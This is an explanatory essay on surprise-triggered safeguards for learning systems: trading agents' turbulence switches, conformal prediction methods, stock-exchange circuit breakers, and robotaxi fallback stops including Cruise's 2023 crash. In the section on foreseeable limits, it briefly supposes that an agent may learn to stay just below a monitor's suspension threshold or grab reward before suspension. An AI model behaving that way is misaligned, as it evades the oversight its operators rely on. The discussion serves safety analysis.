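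The operators kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some energy savings. Savings still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the training data grew. This figure and the earlier 40% may not use the same baseline, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the limits reduced savings. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often the fallback took over, so its performance in a real shock is unknown.

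*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been a form of predictive control. However, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, say their core reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. In live trials, their algorithm cut energy use by about 9% at a university and 13% at a commercial complex, compared with Trane's rule-based controller.

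Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the controller obeyed limits on its own settings, but not limits on future sensor readings, because those depended on predictions. At each step, the program sampled 100,000 permitted actions and removed those likely to break one of 24 sensor limits, with an allowance for uncertainty. They designed the controller to meet these limits if its predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments when necessary. The buildings could tolerate a small amount of violation, and the controller retrained every day on the latest data.

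## Market learners that tighten or stop after a surprise

Software that trades shares can retrain on recent prices, as the cooling controller did on recent sensor data, but a crash can do most of its damage before the next retraining. Some designers therefore add a rule that reacts to an extreme day immediately, before anyone knows what caused it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested such a rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, using market data that included the crash of March 2020.

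Their agent traded the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies. It consisted of three reinforcement learners: PPO and A2C, which also appeared in the grid-world tests, and DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for actions on a continuous scale, such as how many shares to buy. Every three months, Yang and colleagues retrained all three, and the one with the highest *Sharpe ratio* in a three-month trial traded for the next quarter. This ratio divides the average return above that of a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of returns. A policy chosen for January stayed in use until the end of March, so retraining could not have helped the agent respond to a crash in between.

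### The turbulence index

The rule uses a number called the *turbulence index*, which compares each day's returns with their history:

turbulence = (y − μ) Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)ᵀ

Here y is the list of today's returns, μ is the list of their historical averages, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each stock usually varies and which stocks move together. When the index passes a threshold, the agent sells all its shares and stops buying until the index falls back below the threshold. The rule combines a surprise-triggered restriction with a conservative default, holding cash.

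Suppose two stocks each have an average return of zero and a daily volatility of 1%, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If a and b are today's returns in per cent, the formula becomes:

turbulence = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) ÷ 0.36

If both stocks fall 3%, the index is (9 − 14.4 + 9) ÷ 0.36, or 10. If one rises 3% while the other falls 3%, the middle term changes sign and the index is 90. The second case is far more unusual because these stocks normally move together.

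But an investor with equal amounts in both stocks loses 3% on the first day and nothing on the second. The index measures how unusual a day is, which can differ greatly from how harmful it is. A day when both stocks rise 3% also scores 10, although Yang and colleagues justify the sale by assuming that all prices will fall. Ordinary losses can also add up without triggering a sale. If both stocks fall 1% a day for ten days, the investor loses 9.6%, but the index never exceeds 1.1.

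### The test through March 2020

Yang and colleagues trained the learners on data from January 2009 to September 2015 and used the next three months for the first trial. Trading ran from 4 January 2016 to 8 May 2020, with a starting portfolio of $1 million and a cost of 0.1% on every trade. The baselines were the Dow and a minimum-variance portfolio, which holds the mix of stocks expected to fluctuate least. In the table, the ensemble is the agent that switched between learners each quarter, and the largest loss is the biggest fall from an earlier peak.

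| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 70.4% | 1.30 | 9.7% |
| PPO | 83.0% | 1.10 | 23.7% |
| A2C | 60.0% | 1.12 | 10.2% |
| DDPG | 54.8% | 0.87 | 14.8% |
| Minimum variance | 31.7% | 0.45 | 34.3% |
| Dow | 38.6% | 0.47 | 37.1% |

Yang and colleagues credit the turbulence index with helping the agents survive the crash. But all the learners had the switch and the baselines didn't, so the smaller losses could come from the switch, the learned policies or both. PPO's worst loss was still more than twice A2C's, so the switch didn't put a fixed limit on losses.

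*Evaluation and potential improvements of a deep reinforcement learning model* (Jager, 2021), a student project at the University of Waikato, tested the switch without the learned policies. Buying and holding the Dow had a Sharpe ratio of 0.39, and adding the switch raised it to 1.14. That gain of 0.75 is close to the gap of 0.83 between the ensemble and the Dow in the original test. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculated the ratio slightly differently, but the switch probably accounts for most of the ensemble's advantage. The learned policies still added something, since the ensemble did significantly better over 30 runs than buying and holding with the switch.

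The quarterly competition between learners seems to have added little. The results were just as good when Jager picked each quarter's learner at random, and also when Jager removed the switch and gave the learners the VIX, an index of the volatility that option traders expect. A learner with a suitable warning signal may therefore learn on its own when to hold less, but only if its training data includes relevant examples.

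The original paper doesn't state the threshold, but Jager reports a constant value of 140. If returns followed a bell curve with the historical averages and covariances, the index for 30 stocks would average 30 and pass 140 less than once in a trillion years. It passed 140 within the four-year test, so a bell curve describes extreme days poorly and can't be used to choose the threshold. Jager tried several thresholds on the test period itself and found 140 suitable. On data from 2010 to 2016, a threshold of 140 performed no differently from 120. Jager also considers a constant threshold problematic in a changing market.

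Both studies came after the crash, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of rule and threshold. All 30 of Jager's runs went through the same crash. The runs show how much the results depend on chance during training, but they are only one test of how the switch handles a shock of this size.

### Selling late and buying back late

Yang and colleagues graph the crash period but don't give dates in their text for the sale or the return to the market. The ensemble lost at most 9.7% before it sold, since that was its largest loss over the whole test. Like other restrictions triggered by surprise, the switch takes effect too late to avoid the loss on the first extreme day. With the two stocks above and a threshold of 9, the agent would sell only after losing 3%.

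The agent could also miss the recovery. If both stocks rise 3% the next day, an investor who held on is down only 0.09%, while the agent, which was in cash, is still down 3%. The rise also scores 10, so the agent stays out for another day. If the index then moves back and forth across the threshold, each sale and repurchase costs another 0.2%.

The opposite problem arises if the historical data soon include the crash. Once the estimated volatility of both stocks rises from 1% to 3%, another joint fall of 3% scores only 1.1. The agent would return to the market even though prices are moving as violently as before. The test also assumes that the agent can always sell at the closing price without affecting it. In a real crash there may be few buyers, and the exchange may halt trading.

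*A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System* (2022) replaces the constant threshold with the 90th percentile of all past index values. This is easier to justify, but if the future resembles the past, the system stops trading on about 25 days a year.

More recent tests have removed permanent limits instead of the turbulence switch. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that an agent in a synthetic market earned more without its risk limits, but had an average of 62 orders rejected, up from 22 with them. A strict 20% limit on positions nearly halved the return compared with a 50% limit, but gave the smallest drawdown. In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a drawdown limit earned high returns, but they were less impressive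 relative to the risk.

### Widening a forecast after each miss

A less drastic response is to keep forecasting but report more uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* turns any forecast into an interval using past errors. For a 10% miss rate, it makes each interval just wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. This works if past and future errors are interchangeable, but after a crash they no longer are.

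Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the interval respond to its own record. After each forecast, their method applies this update:

new setting = old setting + step size × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A setting of 10% gives an interval covering 90% of past errors, a setting of 5% gives one covering 95%, and a setting below zero gives an infinitely wide interval. The update has the same form as the commuter's rule for travel times, but it corrects the width of the interval, not the forecast. It therefore needs no hypothesis about what changed, which makes it attractive when errors are uninformative.

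With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. They proved that, over T steps, the average miss rate always satisfies:

distance from target ≤ (larger of start and 1 − start, plus step size) ÷ (T × step size)

With a starting value of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.905 ÷ (0.005 × T). This is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps (roughly 4 years of daily trading data) and 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps (roughly 40 years).

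The proof first shows that the setting can never move far outside the range from 0 to 100%. If it falls below zero, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 100%, the interval is empty and must miss, so the setting falls. Misses therefore can't keep exceeding the target by a fixed amount, because that would eventually push the setting far outside the range. The proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes arise, so the guarantee covers every possible sequence, even one chosen by an adversary.

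Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of individual stocks, measured as the squared daily return. They forecast it with a standard model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, intervals with a fixed setting missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals' miss rate stayed close to the 10% target. Gibbs and Candès present four stocks chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 they examined.

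Each miss rate is an average over 500 trading days, about two years. Twenty misses in a row, which could cover the worst month of a crisis, would account for only 4 percentage points of that average.

### The step on which the shock lands

A guarantee about the average miss rate doesn't restrict when the misses happen. Over 10,000 days, a 10% miss rate allows 1,000 misses. If 500 of those days are crash days, the intervals can miss on every one of them and still meet the target.

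A forecaster could also meet this guarantee with useless intervals that are infinite on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth. The miss rate would be exactly 10% in any market, but the intervals would contain no information about prices. In practice, the quality of adaptive conformal inference therefore depends on the underlying forecasts and on how quickly the setting responds. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Gibbs and Candès also prove that the miss rate is close to the target at most individual steps, but only if the shifts are small and the forecasting method is simple.

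On the day of the shock, the interval reflects only earlier data. The first miss then reduces the setting from 10% to 9.55%, which hardly widens the interval. Suppose every error after the shock is larger than all 1,250 before it and the forecasts don't improve. The interval then takes 19 misses to become as wide as the new errors, even though each new error joins the history from which the method calculates the interval. A fixed setting would need 126 misses, so the adaptive method cuts the delay from half a year to about a month, which is still a long time in a crash.

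A larger step size shortens the delay. At 0.05, three misses in a row make the interval infinite. The bound also falls, to 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. But a larger step also makes the intervals swing between very narrow and very wide, which is partly why Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005. In their analysis, the best step size depends on how much the distribution shifts, which nobody knows before an unmodelled shock.

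The update also does not depend on the size of a miss. A return just outside the interval lowers the setting by 0.45 points, the same as a fall of 30%.

### Applying the rule to actions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, address this last problem by adjusting an agent's actions according to their losses:

new setting = old setting + step size × (acceptable loss − actual loss)

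The setting determines how boldly the agent acts, for example how fast a robot runs a conveyor belt. A loss above the acceptable level makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below that level lets it become bolder. The method works without identifying the cause of the loss, and it does not respond to forecasting errors that do no harm.

The guarantee requires a setting cautious enough to keep the average loss acceptable within some number of steps, K, whatever happens. If the agent starts at or above this safe setting, then after t steps, for any t of at least K:

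average loss ≤ acceptable loss + ((starting setting − safe setting) ÷ step size + K) ÷ t

A safe setting always exists for forecasts, because an infinitely wide interval contains every possible outcome. Whether a safe action exists depends on the situation. An investor can usually hold cash, but a car on ice may have no safe option within the next few seconds.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians, whose movements came from recordings of real people. A setting controlled how strongly the robot avoided people, and the aim was to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres. The table shows the results for one recording.

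| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Always very cautious | never | 2.27 m | no |
| Adaptive conformal inference, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | yes, in all three |
| Conformal decision rule, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal decision rule, step sizes 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | no |

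The planner that used adaptive conformal inference widened its predictions after any error, including errors about distant pedestrians. When the predicted area became infinite, no path was left, so the robot stopped, which was its conservative default. Stopping wasn't safe in a moving crowd because people sometimes walked into the robot.

The decision rule avoided collisions only when its step size was large enough. Even then, the robot came within 1.3 metres of someone. The target was an average distance of 2 metres, and here again we can learn little about the worst moment from an average.

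In a second simulation, an agent bought a stock if its whole forecast interval was above zero, bet against it if the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise did nothing. This rule kept the agent's losses within a 25% annual limit even when the forecasts were worse than useless. But the simulated prices had a constant volatility of 20% a year and no jumps. A 5% fall within an hour would be more than ten standard deviations from the average, so the agent practically never faced a crash.

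The proof also requires a maximum loss per step, and Lekeufack and colleagues count any larger loss as equal to that maximum. Like the bandit guarantees, this guarantee therefore does not protect against a fatal first error.

### What each trigger measures

When returns follow a bell curve, the turbulence index is the usual measure of surprise, expressed on a different scale. The conformal methods respond to misses or losses, whether or not these are surprising. Wang and colleagues, who used darts to illustrate the limits of the usual measure, propose a fourth signal: whether the learner's inputs still help it predict the outputs.

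*Mutual information* measures how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the output. *Mutual information surprise* is the change in its estimated value after a batch of new observations. The change counts as a surprise if it is above or below a calculated range. A rise can mean the learner has discovered something new, while a fall can mean the data have become noisier or the learner keeps collecting the same information.

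| Trigger | What it measures | Data needed to react | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence index | how unusual one day's returns are | one day | steady losses of ordinary size |
| Adaptive conformal inference | how often forecasts miss | one miss, with a small effect | how large the misses are |
| Conformal decision theory | losses from recent actions | one loss | dangers that have not yet caused a loss |
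| Mutual information surprise | how well inputs predict outputs | at least two observations | danger in a new area where the old relationship holds |

Wang and colleagues compared measures of surprise on a simple task in which the output was the last digit of the input. After 100 examples with inputs up to 30, they introduced inputs up to 100 without changing the rule. The usual measure spiked repeatedly, while mutual information surprise stayed within its range. Mutual information surprise fell below that range when they replaced the new outputs with random digits, and rose above it when inputs above 30 followed a different rule.

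They then used the trigger to manage data for a simulated pollution map, where a new source appeared every 50 time steps. After a surprise, the program either changed how widely it sampled or kept old and new data in separate branches until one of them proved unreliable. This reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. A rival trigger added up ordinary surprise and discarded all earlier data when the total passed 2.3. It went off constantly and made the errors between 3 and 37 times as large as with no trigger. It was a weak competitor because the surprise from just four events with a probability of one half each adds up to 2.8, a build-up that CUSUM avoids.

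Mutual information surprise would probably be a poor alarm for stock trading, because returns are so hard to predict. In Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation, even the good forecasts had a correlation of only 0.1 with the actual returns, which for normally distributed data is about 0.005 nats of mutual information. With 1,250 old observations and 20 new ones, Wang and colleagues' range would allow a fall roughly ten times as large, so the forecasts could stop working entirely without setting off the alarm.

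## Trading halts on stock exchanges

A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops every trader, whereas the turbulence switch stopped only one trading agent. When a share index has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close, the exchange halts trading in all shares for a fixed time. The halt is a restriction triggered by surprise, and an outside authority imposes it on a whole population of learners, some human and some algorithmic.

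US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms, sets out the current rule. It depends on the one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies:

- A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
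- A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The first two halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m.

When a price suddenly falls to 93, a trader who expected 100 knows that something is wrong, but often can't tell from the difference whether the cause is bad news, a faulty algorithm or panic. A trading halt gives people time to find out. It may also interrupt a run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, say that circuit breakers are the standard tool against such runs but are poorly understood.

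### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a large trader began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. The trader used an algorithm that followed trading volume and ignored price and time. An earlier sale of about this size had taken the trader more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini fell fastest at the end, losing about 5% in four and a half minutes. Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors, who classified more than 15,000 trading accounts, concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling.

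At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to rise, even though the algorithm continued to sell until 2:51. In their slides, staff at the SEC and CFTC (2010), the two US market regulators, date the rebound from this pause.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out the cause of the crash, which regulators took almost five months to explain, so it must have helped in another way. CME Group (2010) said that the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders. This explanation is plausible because the market was short of buyers. By 2:45:28, for example, standing orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had dropped to a quarter of their level that morning. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory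 committee later judged that the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event.

The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but selling pressure might have eased at that moment anyway. The pause also covered only futures, and a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about 2:45. The market-wide breaker did not trip. Before 2020 it had halted trading only once, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

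### China's first four days with a breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index passed the 5% threshold, then the 7% threshold within ten minutes of trading resuming. It passed both again on 7 January, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and judged the breakers a failure.

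One weakness was the small gap between the thresholds. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. The next table compares this with the rules in the US and South Korea. The last column shows the chance of reaching the second threshold after the first halt, assuming the index moves at random with a volatility of 3% over the rest of the day.

| Market | First and second thresholds | Effect of the second | Further fall needed | Chance of reaching it |
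|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | 5% and 7% | market closes for the day | 2.1% | 48% |
| United States | 7% and 13% | 15-minute halt | 6.5% | 3% |
| South Korea | 8% and 15% | 20-minute halt | 7.6% | 1% |

In such a volatile market, prices would therefore have had about an even chance of reaching China's second threshold even if nobody had reacted to the rule. But investors could see that the market might soon close, which gave them a reason to sell at once.

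### The magnet effect

Traders who foresee a halt sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor can sell now at a cost of 1%, but expects to lose 5% if a halt prevents the sale. Selling now is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 20%. The sale lowers the price and raises that chance, perhaps from 24% to 26%. A second investor, who faces the same 1% cost but would lose 4% in a halt, has a reason to sell once the chance is above 25%, so the first sale leads to another.

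Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in an early theoretical model that bringing trades forward like this can make prices less stable. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compare a model market with a breaker to the same market without one. Its investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of them. The model works as follows:

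1. While the market is open, an optimist can limit losses by selling shares as the price falls. During a halt this is impossible, so holding shares with borrowed money becomes very risky.
2. As a halt approaches, the optimists sell to repay their loans.
3. The pessimists have to buy these shares, and will do so only at a lower price.
4. Everyone can foresee this, so the price starts to fall before the halt.

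In the model, volatility and trading both rise sharply near the threshold, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower the share price and make its threshold easier to reach. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can harm investors if they trade mainly to share risk, but can help them if they mainly speculate irrationally.

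In this model, all investors see the same news and differ only in how they interpret it, so a halt doesn't give anyone time to find out what happened. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for having a circuit breaker. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers look better in models where some traders know more than others.

### The four US halts of March 2020

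The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted trading four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread. The table follows the MWCB Working Group's timeline and shows changes from the previous close.

| Date | Start of halt | After reopening | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | recovered to −5.5%, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | recovered a little, then fell | −9.5% |
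| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | opened lower, recovered, fell in the last 35 minutes | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it came close on 16 March. The New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days the market stabilised near −7% for most of the rest of the day. But the index closed below −7% on three of the four days, so any calm did not always last until the close. Nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

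Researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report that their empirical analysis supports their model, and the MIT Golub Center observes that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But the WFE, the trade association of stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative afterwards. The exchanges have an interest in showing that their breakers work, but the WFE study also reported a drawback, which Investment Executive notes: the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts.

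Faster falls near the threshold are weak evidence of a magnet effect. A fall that slows down often never reaches 7%, so a sample of halts mostly contains days on which the fall didn't slow. There is also little trading in which to look for the effect, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions.

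On those three mornings, E-Mini futures had already fallen overnight to their own 5% limit. Traders knew the market was likely to open much lower but couldn't tell from futures prices how much lower. CME later raised the overnight limit to 7% and decided to reopen futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that share traders could use futures prices as a guide. The Working Group considered lowering the first threshold for shares to 5%, China's level, but rejected the idea because earlier US triggers had been too low.

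### South Korea's year of halts

Several exchanges have halted trading since then. Indonesia's exchange did so on 18 March 2025 and again on 8 April, amid worldwide falls over US tariffs. Exame's *Circuit breaker* (2026) reports that South Korea and Thailand both halted trading on 4 March 2026, after war broke out in Iran. The Thai index had fallen 8.01%.

South Korea then had many more halts. If its main index, the Kospi, stays at least 8% down for one minute, trading stops for 20 minutes, and a 10-minute auction then sets a single price. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counted the halt of 7 July as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever, so half of all halts until then had come in 2026. The halt on 6 November was the tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), although other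 outlets counted eleven.

The outcomes after these halts varied:

- **28 July:** The halt began with the Kospi about 8% down, but the index closed 10.84% down.
- **15 October:** Trading stopped shortly after noon, and the index closed 7.57% down.
- **6 November:** Trading stopped at 9:03 a.m., two minutes after the opening. The index fell as low as −8.7% but closed 6.02% down.

The day before the November halt, a sell-off in AI shares also took 4.4% off the S&P 500, well short of the threshold for a US trading halt. By 23 November, the Kospi was 48% below its June peak, according to International Business Times Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). A halt can slow a fall within one day, but it can't keep prices up for months if investors now think companies are worth less.

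South Korea also has a milder restriction, the *sidecar*. If Kospi futures rise or fall by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven programme trades in the same direction for five minutes. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 Kospi sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. Because the threshold is fixed, frequent sidecars are likely once volatility rises. If daily returns follow a bell curve with a volatility of 1.5%, the market ends a day at least 5% up or down about once in four or five years. At a volatility of 3%, it does so on about 24 days a year, so a sidecar then gives little indication that a move was surprising.

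Critics argue that traders have adapted. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) describes concerns that investors rush to place orders as the threshold approaches, and that orders pile up during the pause and arrive all at once afterwards. On both 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a full halt. This fits the critics' account, but it would also happen if the news was bad enough to push prices past both thresholds. One economist quoted by Lee called the fall an inevitable correction of an overheated market.

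### Foreseeable limits on other learning agents

A learning agent can adapt to a restriction without understanding it. If a trading program trains in a market with halts and loses money whenever a halt prevents it from selling, it can learn to sell as the market approaches the halt threshold, just by maximising reward. Similarly, if a monitor suspends an agent when its behaviour becomes too unusual, the agent may learn to stay just below the threshold or to collect as much reward as possible before the suspension. A restriction may therefore work less well on agents trained with it than on agents trained without it.

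An exchange can design its restrictions so that traders gain less by acting early. When a major share moves sharply, Hong Kong's exchange keeps its price within a band for five minutes but lets trading continue. Traders then have less reason to rush, because they can still sell. The research jet's safety filter also avoided an abrupt switch, by gradually blending in its backup controller. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of price, and finds that this weakens the magnet effect in its model. China's experience suggests that wide spacing between successive restrictions also helps.

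An exchange's restriction is harder to judge than a robot's. A car's filter has failed if the car hits a lorry, but nobody knows the right price of a share. A fall of 8% may reflect panic or a sensible response to terrible news, so an exchange can't easily count its false alarms. Im notes that the sidecar's trigger can't distinguish a real threat to the market from a temporary imbalance between buyers and sellers.

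Exchanges also have two advantages that most designers of learning agents lack. First, a halt stops everyone, so no trader falls behind a competitor by waiting. An agent that stops alone can miss gains that others still make, as the turbulence-triggered agent did when it missed a recovery, so its owner has a reason to set a high threshold for stopping. Second, a halt freezes the market itself, whereas a car on ice keeps sliding while its controller waits. But an exchange can freeze only its own market. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) notes that US funds holding Korean shares may continue to trade during a halt in Seoul, at prices that can drift from the value of those shares.

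## Robotaxis that stop when unsure: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the 2025 blackout

A driverless taxi that stops in the road obstructs other traffic, unlike an exchange that halts trading, which freezes its own market. Stopping is still the usual conservative default for these cars. It is meant to bring a car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The car can do this by pulling over, or by braking in its lane if it can't do better.

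Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, sorted faults into five levels by how well the car could still drive, according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a minor fault finished its shift or returned to the depot, and one with a more serious fault pulled over. If the main driving system had partly failed, the car slowed gradually and steered away from intersections. If it had failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. Reaching a safer stopping place takes more driving, so the car has to judge correctly what it can still do and what is around it.

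When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it can request advice from remote staff. They don't take control of the car, which typically proceeds once it has their advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. While it waits, the car may stand still in traffic. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry standard on driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in the class of vehicles that still depend on a human to take over.

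### A pedestrian in the path of a Cruise car

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next seconds from the car's camera and sensor data. Its analysis is an annex to the report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote and Cruise filed. In the table, time zero is the moment the Cruise car struck her.

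| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane. |
| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer right, at 31 km/h. |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h. |
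| +0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 s | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second. |
| +1.83 s | The car moves forward again to pull out of traffic. |
| +3.8 s | Traction control reacts to the resistance of her body. |
| +5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to rest. |

After its first stop, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h).

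Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. A driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake, but the Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Cruise car could have reacted faster. By Exponent's calculation, a brake command 0.78 seconds before the second impact would have avoided contact, so a car that braked as soon as the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. The Cruise car had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only against its own, not against each other.

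Exponent still wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the firm is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

### The pull-over that dragged her

The car detected the impact at once, then used its record of nearby objects to work out where on the car the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the laser scanners that supplied this record could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

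After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side impact it was meant to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so it didn't register its position as a valid place to stop and drove on. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) also traces the dragging to the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition when it hadn't detected the person underneath it.

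Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another crash, but not when someone may be under the wheels, which calls for an emergency stop. Cruise's car had both responses as defaults and had to diagnose the collision correctly to choose between them.

Once the car was moving again, its wheels met resistance and turned at different speeds, but the software didn't connect these signals with a person under the car. A simpler rule ended the dragging by stopping the car because the wheel speeds differed, without identifying the cause. This is what a default should do, but the rule took effect four seconds after the car had started to move again, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

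Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that put the rate of such injuries below about 0.6 per million miles, but the record couldn't show how a car would behave after an injury.

### Consequences for Cruise

Cruise's staff met several regulators the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings didn't mention it and relied on a video to show it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned only from another agency that the car had moved again.

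On 24 October, after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. The suspension covered the whole fleet, which is reasonable when every car runs similar software and could make the same mistake. But a restriction triggered by an incident works only if the regulator learns what happened, and for three weeks the DMV's understanding of the collision depended largely on what Cruise chose to point out.

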